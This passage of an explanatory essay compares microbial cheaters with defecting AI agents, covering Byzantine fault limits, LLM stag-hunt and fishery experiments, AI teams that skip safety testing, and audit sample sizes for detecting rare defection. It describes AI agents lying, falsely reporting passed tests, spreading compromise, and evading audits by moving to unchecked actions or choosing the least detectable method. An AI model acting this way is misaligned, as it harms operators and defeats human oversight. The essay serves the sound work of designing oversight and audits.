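Modelling supports the idea that producers withstand cheaters better when they keep some of the enzyme to themselves. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel, 2025) simulated a similar chemostat in which producers could also form a biofilm, a layer of cells on the vessel wall that keeps some of the enzyme close to them. It considered only cases in which producers would be stable without cheaters. With cheaters added, the two types coexisted in 74.2% of simulations, the cheaters disappeared in 13.1%,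 and cheating destroyed the whole population in 0.056%. In the model, however, cheaters never enter the biofilm, and much of the protection may depend on that assumption.

Splitting a population into small groups can also keep the benefits among producers. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017), Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues engineered *E. coli* so that producers released a molecule that helped all cells survive an otherwise lethal antibiotic. A population with 20% producers collapsed under a strong dose, leaving so few cells that when the researchers spread them over many wells, some wells received only producers. Those groups survived the next dose much better than groups of cheaters, and the producers' overall share typically rose again. The researchers confirmed this recovery in a few complete runs and otherwise calculated it from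 the survival of pure groups.

### Antibiotics and the number of producers

Many bacteria make beta-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys ampicillin and related antibiotics. The enzyme protects the cell that makes it and also removes the drug from the surroundings, so sensitive neighbours can survive. The sensitive bacteria are the cheaters, and experimenters can set the stress precisely by changing the dose.

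Yurtsev, Chao and colleagues (2013), in *Bacterial cheating drives the population dynamics of cooperative antibiotic resistance plasmids*, mixed the two types of *E. coli* at an ampicillin concentration 50 times higher than sensitive cells can normally withstand. The producers' share settled at about 25% wherever it had started. From a low start it first jumped to about 95%, because most of the sensitive cells died before the few producers could clear the drug, and then it drifted down. Across a range of conditions, the equilibrium followed a simple rule:

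equilibrium share of producers ∝ A / N

where A is the antibiotic concentration and N is the cell density at the start of each day's growth. Multiplying both sides by N shows that the number of producers depends only on the dose. By this rule, doubling the dose would raise their share from 25% to about 50%, and doubling the density would lower it to about 12.5%. A large population under light stress can carry many cheaters because it still contains enough producers to do the job.

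*Cooperative antibiotic response in coupled biofilm and planktonic E. faecalis communities* (Fernandes Martins, Guardiola-Flores and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in another species. When few cells were resistant at the start, their share rose sharply. When many were, sensitive cells survived and competed with the resistant ones for food. Higher doses strengthened this effect and higher cell densities weakened it. Resistant and sensitive cells were also mixed at random in the biofilms, in the same proportions as in the surrounding liquid. So a biofilm does not always keep cheaters out, although the 2025 chemostat model assumes it does.

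*The Public and Private Benefit of an Impure Public Good* (Smith, Doiron and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations and experiments with bacteria that make beta-lactamase. Populations were most likely to collapse when they started with an intermediate fraction of producers, because producers and cheaters then failed at nearly the same point. Fragility therefore did not increase steadily with the share of cheaters.

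The balance between public and private benefit also changed how populations failed. When the private benefit was relatively large, producers survived after the cheaters had died. When the public benefit was relatively large, cheaters survived at high doses of ampicillin, but a slightly higher dose wiped out the whole population because producers could no longer save themselves.

It can be hard to know in advance how private such a benefit is. Randall and Griffin (2026) conclude in their review, *How social is social resistance?*, that beta-lactamase ranges from almost entirely private to highly shared, depending on the variety of enzyme, where the cell keeps it and how the population is arranged. In one experiment they describe, sensitive *Pseudomonas* exploited resistant neighbours on agar plates but not in liquid. Yurtsev's *E. coli*, however, did share their protection in liquid.

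### When some cheaters raise output

In the two-driver snowdrift game, a population with a share x of cooperators has an average payoff of (b − k/2)(2x − x²), which is highest when everyone cooperates. MacLean and colleagues found an exception in yeast. They started cultures on agar with 0 to 100% producers, let the cells use up all the sugar and counted them. The final count was highest when both producers and non-producers were present.

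Their explanation is that a population of producers alone is wasteful. It releases a burst of glucose, and yeast turns glucose into new cells less efficiently when there is a lot of it. Producers also keep making invertase after the sucrose is gone. Replacing some of them with cheaters makes the glucose supply lower and longer-lasting, and reduces unneeded invertase production.

In the model, this benefit required three conditions together: inefficient use of plentiful sugar, enzyme production that burdened the producers and did not match the amount of sucrose left, and incomplete mixing of the two strains. Experiments supported the first and third conditions, since the benefit disappeared at very low sugar concentrations, where the inefficiency is weak or absent, and in vigorously shaken flasks. The researchers could not easily test the second. Some cheaters can therefore be useful when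 producers make too much of a good, but this does not justify tolerating cheaters in general. Even on the plates, natural selection did not lead to the mixture with the highest output.

| Population | What producers keep | Where the cheater share settles | State of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast with daily dilution (Sanchez and Gore) | About 1% of the sugar | About 91% | Near-normal density, about a fifth of the resilience |
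| Yeast on agar plates (MacLean and colleagues) | Extra sugar, partly because the strains are not fully mixed | Estimated at 54–62% | Higher predicted output than with producers alone |
| *E. coli* in ampicillin (Yurtsev and colleagues) | Full protection at the doses used | About 75% at the main dose | Normal density |
| *Pseudomonas* in a chemostat (Lynn and colleagues) | Nothing extra in the fitted model | About 80% in three of four cultures | Collapse in those three |

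The cheater fraction does not predict which of these populations survive. Survival depends on what producers keep for themselves, how many producers there are and how much stress the population is under. A population can therefore look healthy when it is close to collapse, as the yeast did before its one day of heavy dilution.

### Agents that share a resource

These percentages don't estimate the tolerable f for AI agents, and microbial survival with 91% cheaters is no reason to expect a fleet to survive even 9% defectors. The microbial equilibria exist because cheaters and producers reproduce at different rates, and no comparable process moves a fleet's defecting fraction towards a stable value. A hostile agent could also do more damage than a microbial cheater, because it can corrupt the shared resource itself.

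The gap between output and resilience does carry over to AI populations, because it needs only a shared resource, a limited capacity to maintain it and unseen spare capacity. In the earlier example of a million instances with shared notes, honest checking could correct 2,000 false notes a day. Defectors write 500 false notes a day at f = 0.05% and 1,900 at f = 0.19%. Checking corrects them all in both cases, so the notes look equally clean.

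Suppose a fault halves the checking for ten days. The first fleet still clears its 500 false notes a day. The second falls behind by 900 a day and ends with a backlog of 9,000. When full checking returns, it has only 100 corrections a day to spare, so the backlog takes 90 days to clear, even if no honest instance has copied a false note in the meantime. If honest instances copy more than 100 a day, the backlog never clears.

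An operator could look for this weakness as Sanchez and Gore did, by applying a brief shock and watching the recovery. With AI agents, that could mean temporarily reducing checks on an isolated copy of the system and measuring how quickly the backlog clears. Simulations of AI agents that share a resource allow similar tests without risk to real work.

The result on sudden change applies only partly to AI fleets. A model update can alter every instance at once, like the single large step that killed five of six mixed yeast populations. Introducing the update in stages would limit the shock. But the yeast survived gradual change because growth and selection adjusted the population during the pause. A fleet does not adjust by itself, so a staged update helps only if developers use the time to measure f and fix the problems they find.

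Private benefit has a rough counterpart among AI instances too. An instance whose own task depends on a shared note has a reason to keep checking it when other instances stop. Whether AI agents respond to such reasons is an empirical question. Operators can also divide a shared resource among separate groups, so that defectors in one group cannot spoil the notes of the rest. Separation worked for the engineered *E. coli* because some groups happened to contain only producers, but with copies of one model, a fault in the weights would be present in every group.

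## How few defectors spoil a group of AI agents

Some yeast cultures thrive with 91% cheaters, but one defector among four AI agents can stop the group from achieving anything. Much of the difference comes from how a group combines its members' actions. A team that needs everyone to take part tolerates far fewer defectors than a committee that votes, even with the same agents.

### One traitor among three

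Computer scientists have had an exact limit for one version of this problem since 1980. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, asked how many faulty computers a network can contain if the sound ones must still agree with each other. A fault here can be anything from a random error to a deliberate lie, and a faulty computer may send different messages to different recipients. They proved that n computers can tolerate t faulty ones only if

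n ≥ 3t + 1

so fewer than a third can be faulty. Four computers can tolerate one fault, 100 can tolerate 33, and a million can tolerate 333,333. Before this proof, according to a later note on the paper, people generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) uses a story about an army to explain why three agents are too few to tolerate one defector. The story is why arbitrary faults are now called Byzantine. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. One of the three is a traitor, and the others don't know which. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and they must obey the commander if he is loyal.

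Suppose lieutenant A is ordered to attack, but lieutenant B tells him that the order was to retreat. B may be a traitor lying about a loyal commander's order, or B may be honest and the commander a traitor who gave them different orders. A receives the same messages either way, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if B is loyal and was ordered to retreat, B has to retreat for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore always split two loyal lieutenants. More rounds of messages don't help, because a traitor can keep lying consistently.

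A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant now has three reports to compare: his own order and what each of the other two lieutenants claims to have received. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the true reports outnumber the lie two to one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision. The limit has the same cause in larger groups, because t traitors among only 3t generals can act together as one of three equal blocs, which recreates the case of three generals.

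The proof assumes that designers know the maximum number of faulty computers, but not which ones are faulty. It also assumes that honest computers follow the procedure exactly and always pass on what they heard, and that every message arrives intact and its recipient knows who sent it. Even then, the procedure guarantees only that the honest computers agree, and they may agree on something false.

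The limit is looser if computers sign their messages and nobody can forge another's signature. A faulty computer then can't misreport a message without exposing itself, and Pease and colleagues show that the honest computers can agree on who said what, however many are faulty. If they then decide by a vote, honest computers must still outnumber faulty ones, so tolerating t faulty computers takes at least 2t + 1 in total. AI agents could sign their messages too, but a signature proves only who wrote a message, so an agent can still sign a false report that its tests passed.

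### Honest agents that make mistakes

In the proof, an honest computer does exactly what the procedure requires, but an honest language-model agent may answer the same question differently on different occasions and can even contradict itself. In the experiments in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), 29 of 12,600 answers from honest agents were the opposite of the choice the agent's own reasoning had reached.

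An honest mistake can count toward the one-third limit just as a lie does. Suppose 30 of 100 agents are defectors, where the limit is 33. If each of the other 70 independently sends a wrong report 5% of the time, the total number of faulty agents exceeds 33 in about 47% of decisions. At the 0.2% rate of those self-contradictions, the total would almost never exceed 33. A group close to the limit therefore needs honest members that are also very reliable.

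The number of faulty agents can also change during a run. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others that trust it, until the whole network is compromised. Ten agents can tolerate three faults, so a single compromised agent that compromises three more would break the guarantee. Copies of one model may also fail together, so t could jump from zero to n at once.

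### A hunt that needs everyone

El Mir and colleagues used a stag hunt, a game about a joint project that pays off only if everybody takes part, to test how defectors affect a group. Four agents, each running on a different model, played 20 games of five rounds in each condition. In every round, each agent broadcast one word and then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose the stag, each earned 10 points. Otherwise the stag hunters earned nothing and the hare hunters earned 3. The defectors were scripts that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hares.

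| Defectors among the four | Successful stag hunts | Other agents choosing stag, all rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Other agents' points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 89% | 98% | 91% | 85% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 98% | 43% | 38% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 43% | 100% | 23% | 33% | 1.7 |

The two zeros follow from the rules, because no stag hunt can succeed if one player always hunts hares. Hunting hares is the sensible response to a permanent defector, and an agent that trusted the first message and then switched to hares for good would have averaged 2.4 points a round. With one defector, the honest agents actually averaged 1.5. Of the 6.5 points a round they lost, the unanimity rule and one round of misplaced trust account for 5.6, and their persistence with the stag for only 0.9. With a second defector, their average rose slightly because more of them stopped hunting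 the stag.

Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for good after the first betrayal, but Qwen and Llama usually didn't. These persistent models earned 0.45 points a round, while the others earned 2.42. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide in repeated two-player games. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were often easy to exploit, while models trained to reason at length tended to pursue short-term gains. Reminding the reasoning models to maximise their total over all rounds made several of them better at returning cooperation.

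These reactions are easier to see when the defector is less consistent. El Mir and colleagues also tried one that hunted hares only half the time, so about half of all hunts could still succeed. Nearly 40% of hunts would have succeeded if the other three agents had behaved as they did without a defector, but only 12% did. The loss of trust therefore caused many failures beyond those the rule made inevitable.

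A rule that required only three hunters to catch the stag might have prevented much of this. With one permanent defector, all three honest agents hunted the stag in the first round of 19 of the 20 games. Under that rule they would have caught it in those rounds and had less reason to give up. The study did not test such a rule. It also instructed its agents to maximise their own scores, which a company usually would not do, so the agents that switched to hunting hares were not violating their instructions.

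Groups could also fail without any defector. Hunts succeeded 5% of the time when the prompt told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, but every time when the experimenters hid the same messages without telling them. El Mir and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' reasoning about players they couldn't see. But the prompt that disclosed the restriction also asked whether it was safe to cooperate, which may have caused some of the caution.

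### Greedy agents and random neighbours

Sharing a resource doesn't formally require unanimity, but one defector in four can still be too many. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put four agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. In each round the agents negotiated and decided how much to take. The researchers made one agent uncooperative in one of six ways, including open greed, false promises and threats. Another model planned that agent's moves in advance and revised the plan after each round.

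With GPT-4.1-mini, every cooperative group kept the resource going for all 12 rounds. No group with a defector did, and in those groups the resource lasted 5.2 rounds on average. With GPT-5-mini, adding a defector reduced the share of groups that lasted from 100% to 20%. Only these two models achieved perfect stability without defectors, although the paper's summary presents it as the normal result for cooperative agents. With Llama 3.3 70B, just 20% of cooperative groups lasted, and with Mistral 7B the resource ran out after about one round whether or not a defector was present. Tolerance for defectors can't be measured in groups that fail to manage the fishery even when every agent cooperates.

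How quickly a group collapsed also depended on the kind of defection. Groups collapsed fastest when the defector was openly greedy or rushed to take resources early. They lasted longer when it made false promises, and longest when it punished others, because a punishing defector began to take too much only after another agent had.

In the cooperative GPT groups, each agent took about 10 units a round, while one plan for a greedy agent took 25. One such agent in four raises total use from 40 units to 55, an increase of 38%. More generally, suppose that a resource can withstand a proportion M more use than honest agents make of it, and that each defector takes T times an honest share. Then

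tolerable fraction = M / (T − 1)

If M is 10% and T is 2.5, the group can tolerate 6.7% defectors. If nothing stops a defector from taking 1,000 shares, the group can tolerate only 0.01%. Capping what any one agent can take may therefore protect a fleet more than reducing the number of defectors.

Defectors do less damage when each one affects only a few others. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 agents on a grid, where each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. In each pairing, two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors both got nothing. The researchers then replaced between 10% and 90% of the model agents with ones that chose at random.

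The researchers wanted to know how well AI agents imitate people, so they compared each mixture of model and random agents with an earlier experiment on human players. People had cooperated 37% of the time, and the model agents did so 29% of the time. The average gap from the human results was smallest, at under 4 percentage points, when 60% of agents were random. It never exceeded 11 points, so there was no sudden collapse at any share of random agents.

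This is weak evidence that such a population can tolerate defectors, because a random agent cooperates half the time, more often than the model agents did. The payoffs are more informative. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 28 units a round, or 21 if one neighbour defects. One defector therefore directly reduces the income of four of the 625 agents by a quarter each, whereas one defector in the stag hunt makes every other player lose its entire payoff.

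### Teams in which nobody checks

Honest agents are useful against defectors only if they notice problems and act on them, and in teams they often don't. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders that all ran on the same Claude model. No agent was a defector. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

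Teams made worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent that runs the same model, or even by testing the team on another task.

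Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Coders stuck to their own parts of the program. The teams ran the whole program on real data less often than single agents did, so they discovered fewer failures, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes accounted statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on news recommendations, where the effect could have been due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

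Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. In some runs, coders reviewed each other's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. In others, the prompt made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or told coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others.

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, the specification alone by 15, and the two together by 32, which put teams slightly ahead of single agents. On news recommendations, the lead alone made almost no difference, and the two together gained 8.5 of the about 12 points needed to close the gap with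 single agents.

An operator therefore shouldn't assume that an agent's eight colleagues will each audit its work. But making one agent responsible for safety concentrates the risk in that agent. If a company divided a million instances into teams of nine and 0.1% of instances were defectors, about 110 teams would have a defector as their safety lead, and that lead would have permission to change anything. Someone outside each team would need to check its lead more closely than its other agents.

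### Decision rules and group size

The number of defectors a group can tolerate thus depends heavily on its decision rule. The table assumes that honest agents make no mistakes and all vote the same way where there is a vote.

| How the group works | Limit on defectors | Group of 4 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must take part | None | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement through unsigned private messages | Fewer than a third | 1 | 33 |
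| Majority vote that everyone can see | Fewer than half | 1 | 49 |
| Shared resource with 10% to spare, defectors taking 2.5 shares | Under 7% | 0 | 6 |
| Independent work | No threshold, since losses grow in proportion | Each defector spoils a quarter of the work | Each defector spoils 1% |

Results from groups of a few agents don't scale directly to millions. In a group of four, a single defector is 25% of the agents, which is 250 times the 0.1% in the example fleet. None of these experiments with planted defectors tested a fraction close to 0.1%.

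As a group grows, defectors can also more easily block a unanimous decision but are less likely to win a majority vote. If 0.1% of instances are defectors and the operator forms groups at random, a group of four contains no defector 99.6% of the time, a group of 1,000 only 37% of the time, and a group of a million almost never. If 10% of instances were defectors, they would hold a majority on 2.8% of three-member committees but on only about one in six million committees of 25. The protection from larger committees assumes that instances defect independently. It disappears if a shared flaw makes most of a committee defect at once, or if defectors can arrange to sit on the same committee.

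The agents' behaviour may also change with the size and membership of a group. El Mir and colleagues repeated the one-defector stag hunt with two to six players, and most models reacted in much the same way at every size. But GPT-4o always switched to hares for good after a betrayal in groups of four, and did so in fewer than half of its games in groups of five and six. Because the researchers added a different model each time they enlarged the group, it isn't clear whether GPT-4o was responding to the number of players or to which models were playing.

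## How many audits it takes to find rare defection

A limit on defectors is useful only if the operator knows roughly how many there are. Most operators can't carefully examine everything a large fleet does, so they have to estimate the defecting fraction f from a sample. The sample must be larger when defection is rare, and even larger when audits often miss it.

### The chance of finding at least one

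Suppose auditors pick an action at random. It is a defection with probability f, and if it is, the audit recognises it with probability d. One audit therefore finds a defection with probability fd. If n audits are independent, all of them fail to find one with probability (1 − fd)^n, so

chance of finding at least one defection = 1 − (1 − fd)^n

When fd is small, (1 − fd)^n is very close to e^(−nfd), which falls to 5% when nfd is about 3. A 95% chance of finding at least one defection therefore takes about

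n = 3 / (fd)

audits. For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6. With f at 0.1% and d at 0.5, the exact formula gives 5,990 audits and the shortcut gives 6,000.

| Defecting fraction f | Audits needed if d = 0.9 | If d = 0.5 | If d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67 | 120 | 600 |
| 1% | 330 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,300 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 33,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

Researchers already plan audits of AI systems this way, though usually for failures much more common than 0.1%. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues looked for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as correct answers left where the agent can find them, in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). They calculated that ruling out a flaw that affects 5% of transcripts takes about 75 clean reviews by people who recognise 80% of the flaws, or 120 by software that recognises half. *Comprehension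 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether research staff still understand work that AI has done for them. A 99% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 17 such audits if a quarter would end in failure, but about 4,600 if one in 1,000 would. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses 96 repeated runs, enough to put an upper limit of 5% on the rate of an event that never occurs in them. An event with a 1% rate would have only a 62% chance of occurring at least once in 96 runs.

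The formula assumes that each audit examines an instance drawn independently at random from the whole fleet. Suppose 0.1% of instances defect in everything they do and the rest never defect. Auditors who examine one action from each of 6,000 instances have a 95% chance of finding a defection. If they examine 100 actions from each of 60 instances, which is the same amount of work, the chance is about 6%, because all 60 instances are probably honest.

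The formula also assumes that audits fail independently. An auditor who always recognises half of all tricks and never recognises the other half has an average d of 0.5. But no number of audits by this auditor will catch a defector that uses a trick the auditor can't recognise, and copies of one model may well use the same trick.

### When fleet size matters

The size of the fleet does not appear in the formula. In a finite fleet, auditors who never examine the same action twice need slightly fewer audits, and nuclear inspectors use a formula that allows for this. The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether countries divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, calculates its sample as

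n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

rounded up, where N is the number of items, D is the number of falsified items and β is the accepted chance of picking none of them. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified item they measure. For a 95% chance of finding one of 10 defections among 10,000 actions, it gives 2,589 audits. For 1,000 defections among a million actions, it gives 2,992. The fleet is a hundred times larger, but the sample grows by only 16%.

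Auditing a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. With f at 0.1% and d at 0.5, auditing 1% of a million actions has a 99% chance of finding a defection, but auditing 1% of 10,000 has a 5% chance. The North American Plant Protection Organization teaches inspectors of plant shipments that percentage sampling "is not technically defensible".

Fleet size matters a great deal, however, when the danger comes from a fixed number of defections. Nuclear inspectors face this problem because a bomb takes the same amount of material however much a country owns. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies that each contain 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 75 kg from such fuel, and diverting that much would mean replacing 15 assemblies with dummies. Five random checks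 give at least an even chance of picking a dummy. If the plant had 1,000 assemblies, the 15 dummies would be ten times rarer, and inspectors would need 46 checks to reach even odds.

A perfect auditor looking for a single defection among a million actions would have to examine 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore can't protect a company if a single defection, such as deleting a backup, would ruin it.

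According to Geist, inspectors aim for a 90% chance of detection with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a country could use directly in a weapon, and 50% with less dangerous material. At the plant with 100 assemblies, raising the target from 50% to 90% would increase the number of checks from 5 to 15.

### What clean audits prove

Auditors can also use the formula in reverse. If n audits find no defection, the 95% upper bound on f is about

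3 / (nd)

This means if f were any higher, the auditors would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. After 6,000 clean audits with d at 0.5, the bound is 0.1%. The company in the earlier example could tolerate a false-closure rate of 0.054% on customers' complaints, and it would need about 7,000 clean audits with d at 0.8 to show that it was within this limit. A backup operator that could tolerate one defection in a million would need about 3 million clean audits even with d at 0.99, which is more than the example fleet does in three days.

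A run of clean audits, like a low number of alerts, is weak evidence that f is low unless the estimate of d is reliable. If d might be as low as 0.01, the same 6,000 clean audits are compatible with an f of 5%.

When audits do find defections, the best estimate of f is the number found divided by nd. Three defections in 6,000 audits with d at 0.5 give an estimate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus half the estimate takes about 31,000 audits. Showing that f is not high therefore takes far fewer audits than measuring it.

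### Measuring the detection probability

Auditors usually estimate d from the share of planted cases they recognise, such as the synthetic attacks AI companies use, because real defections are too scarce. Mohl and colleagues calculated that it takes about 100 confirmed cases to measure a detection probability of around 85% to within 9 percentage points. To collect that many, people have to screen about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains a case, and 100,000 if one in 1,000 does.

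Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the correct solution in advance to create examples of improper access to answers. The agents often still did the task honestly, sometimes failing it, and their transcripts rarely showed clearly that they had the solution. The scanning software almost always flagged transcripts from agents told to reveal their access, but the researchers considered such cases "much less realistic".

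Detection of naturally occurring flaws varied widely. The researchers ran the scanners on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the results with human judgments. GPT-5.4 detected 93% of the tasks that agents could pass by guessing, but only 25% of those with ambiguous answer formats. Sonnet 4.6 detected only 17% of the cases in which a tool had failed. For defections, d may be lower than these figures suggest, because they exclude flaws that the human graders missed and nobody had tried to hide the flaws.

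Suppose a company measures d as 0.9 on planted cases, but its auditors recognise only a tenth of real defections. After 6,000 clean audits, it will believe that f is below 0.06%, when the evidence supports only the claim that f is below 0.5%.

Nuclear inspectors guard against this by assuming that a diverter will choose the method they are least likely to detect. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains how. A diverter who wants a certain amount of material can empty a few items or take a little from many. Emptied items are easy to recognise, but a sample may contain none because there are so few. If the diverter takes a little from many items, the sample will probably include some, but the shortfall in each may look like measurement error. Inspectors calculate the detection probability for each number of falsified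 items and report the lowest.

In another of Geist's examples, a diverter wants 75 kg from 200 items of 5 kg each, and could empty 15 items or take 7.5% from all 200. Inspectors treat a shortfall as real only if it exceeds three times the measurement's typical error. If that error is 5%, they have about a 5% chance of recognising a 7.5% shortfall, according to the formula that Bevill and colleagues give. If the error is 1%, they will recognise it almost every time, and one such measurement is enough because every item is short. Geist's plan for a 50% chance of detection therefore combines six quick checks for emptied items with three moderately precise measurements and one very precise one.

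An AI agent may similarly choose between one conspicuous theft and a thousand tiny ones, so a company should measure d separately for each kind of defection and use the lowest value to bound f.

### Defections before the first catch

An operator can know f accurately and still suffer heavy losses. The precision of the estimate depends on how many audits it carries out, but the harm depends on the share of all actions that it audits. If auditors examine a share a of actions at random, they catch each defection with probability ad. The average number of defections up to and including the first one caught is therefore

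1 / (ad)

With a at 1% and d at 0.5, this is 200, so on average 199 defections go through before the first catch. Half the time, auditors make their first catch by the 139th defection, but one time in 20 they miss nearly 600 first.

A lower f doesn't reduce this number, but the defections take longer to happen. In a fleet that takes a million actions a day, 200 defections take about five hours if f is 0.1%, and 20 days if it is 0.001%.

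Fleet size also affects how many defections occur by the first catch. Suppose f is 0.1%, d is 0.5 and auditors examine 6,000 actions a day. They have at least a 95% chance of finding a defection on the first day whether the fleet takes 10,000 actions a day or a million. But they examine 60% of the smaller fleet's actions and only 0.6% of the larger fleet's, so the average number of defections by the first catch is about three in the smaller fleet and 333 in the larger one.

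Even if auditors examined every action, with a chance d of 0.5 of catching each defection, an average of two defections would occur by the first catch. Raising the audit rate a reduces the losses from defection but costs more money, so the best rate depends on the size of those losses and the cost of each audit.

### False alarms and a second review

An operator that wants to examine most of its fleet's work has to automate the audits, and even an accurate automated auditor will then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines a million actions with f at 0.1%, d at 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 defections and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest actions, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. In general, if p is the false-positive rate,

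share of flags that are correct = fd / (fd + (1 − f)p)

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. The IAEA generally accepts a false-alarm probability of around 1%, but an inspector who measures ten items at that rate will have a false alarm in only about one inspection in ten.

Existing scanners can do much worse. When Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for failed tools, it wrongly flagged 11% of the transcripts without this flaw, and only 16% of its flags were correct. Commands often fail for innocent reasons, and the scanner may have lacked the context to tell which failures mattered. Roughly 3% of the transcripts had the flaw. If 0.1% had, about one flag in 150 would have been correct.

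The usual remedy is two-stage auditing, in which a cheap screen checks every action and a more expensive reviewer checks only those it flags. Suppose the screen above costs one cent per action and a careful review costs $5. If reviewers also have a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, they confirm 810 defections and wrongly confirm about 100 honest actions, so 89% of the confirmed cases are real. The total cost is about $64,000. Spending the same amount on careful reviews of randomly chosen actions would catch about 12 defections.

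Reviewers never see what the screen misses, so the screen should miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Using two different models can help. Mohl and colleagues counted a transcript as flagged if either model flagged it, which caught 61% of the ambiguous answer formats, compared with 45% for the better model alone. The share of sound transcripts wrongly flagged rose from 11% to 13%.

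To find out what the screen misses, reviewers also need to examine a random sample of the actions it did not flag. Mohl and colleagues aimed to sample 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. They weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented, because otherwise the flagged ones would have counted for too much. In the example above, if reviewers examined 1,000 of the 989,110 unflagged actions and found one defection, it would represent about 989 defections among all the unflagged ones.

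Even if the sample contained no defections, there could still be up to about 3,300 among the unflagged actions. If there were that many, the screen would be catching only about a fifth of all defections, not 90%. A company that reviews few unflagged actions can therefore have a poor screen without knowing it.

### Random and risk-weighted sampling

Auditors catch more defections if they look where defection is most likely. Suppose a fleet takes a million actions, and the 5% that are risky, such as payments and changes to permissions, contain 800 of its 1,000 defections. With d at 0.5, 10,000 audits spread evenly across all actions catch about 5 defections, while 10,000 audits of only the risky actions catch about 80.

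But if auditors checked only risky actions and the defectors all moved to the other 95%, the auditors would catch none and might conclude that defection had stopped. Using 8,000 audits on risky actions and 2,000 at random on the rest would reduce the catch from 80 to about 64. If the defectors then moved, the 2,000 audits would catch about one a day, so the auditors would probably notice within three days.

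Auditors also need the random share to track f over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends choosing some audits at random, or by sampling each unit of an organisation separately, so that managers can follow trends. If auditors look only where warning signs appear, they may find more defections just because the signs have become better at predicting defection.

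Choosing which signs to use is harder when agents may be dishonest. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a confidence score to choose which of an AI system's decisions a reviewer checks. The score can be the system's own stated confidence or the judgment of a separate AI verifier. Stated confidence may help to find honest mistakes, but a defecting agent can claim to be certain, so the separate verifier is the safer choice. The method also assumes that the reviewer corrects every error it examines, so d is effectively 1, which is optimistic when agents try to hide their defections.

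Nuclear inspectors sort material into groups of similar items, called strata, and sample each one separately. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that, in the theory of arms-control inspections, inspectors should put more effort into the strata where violators gain most, and that violations will also be concentrated there. So a high number of violations in a heavily inspected stratum doesn't show that the effort is misplaced.

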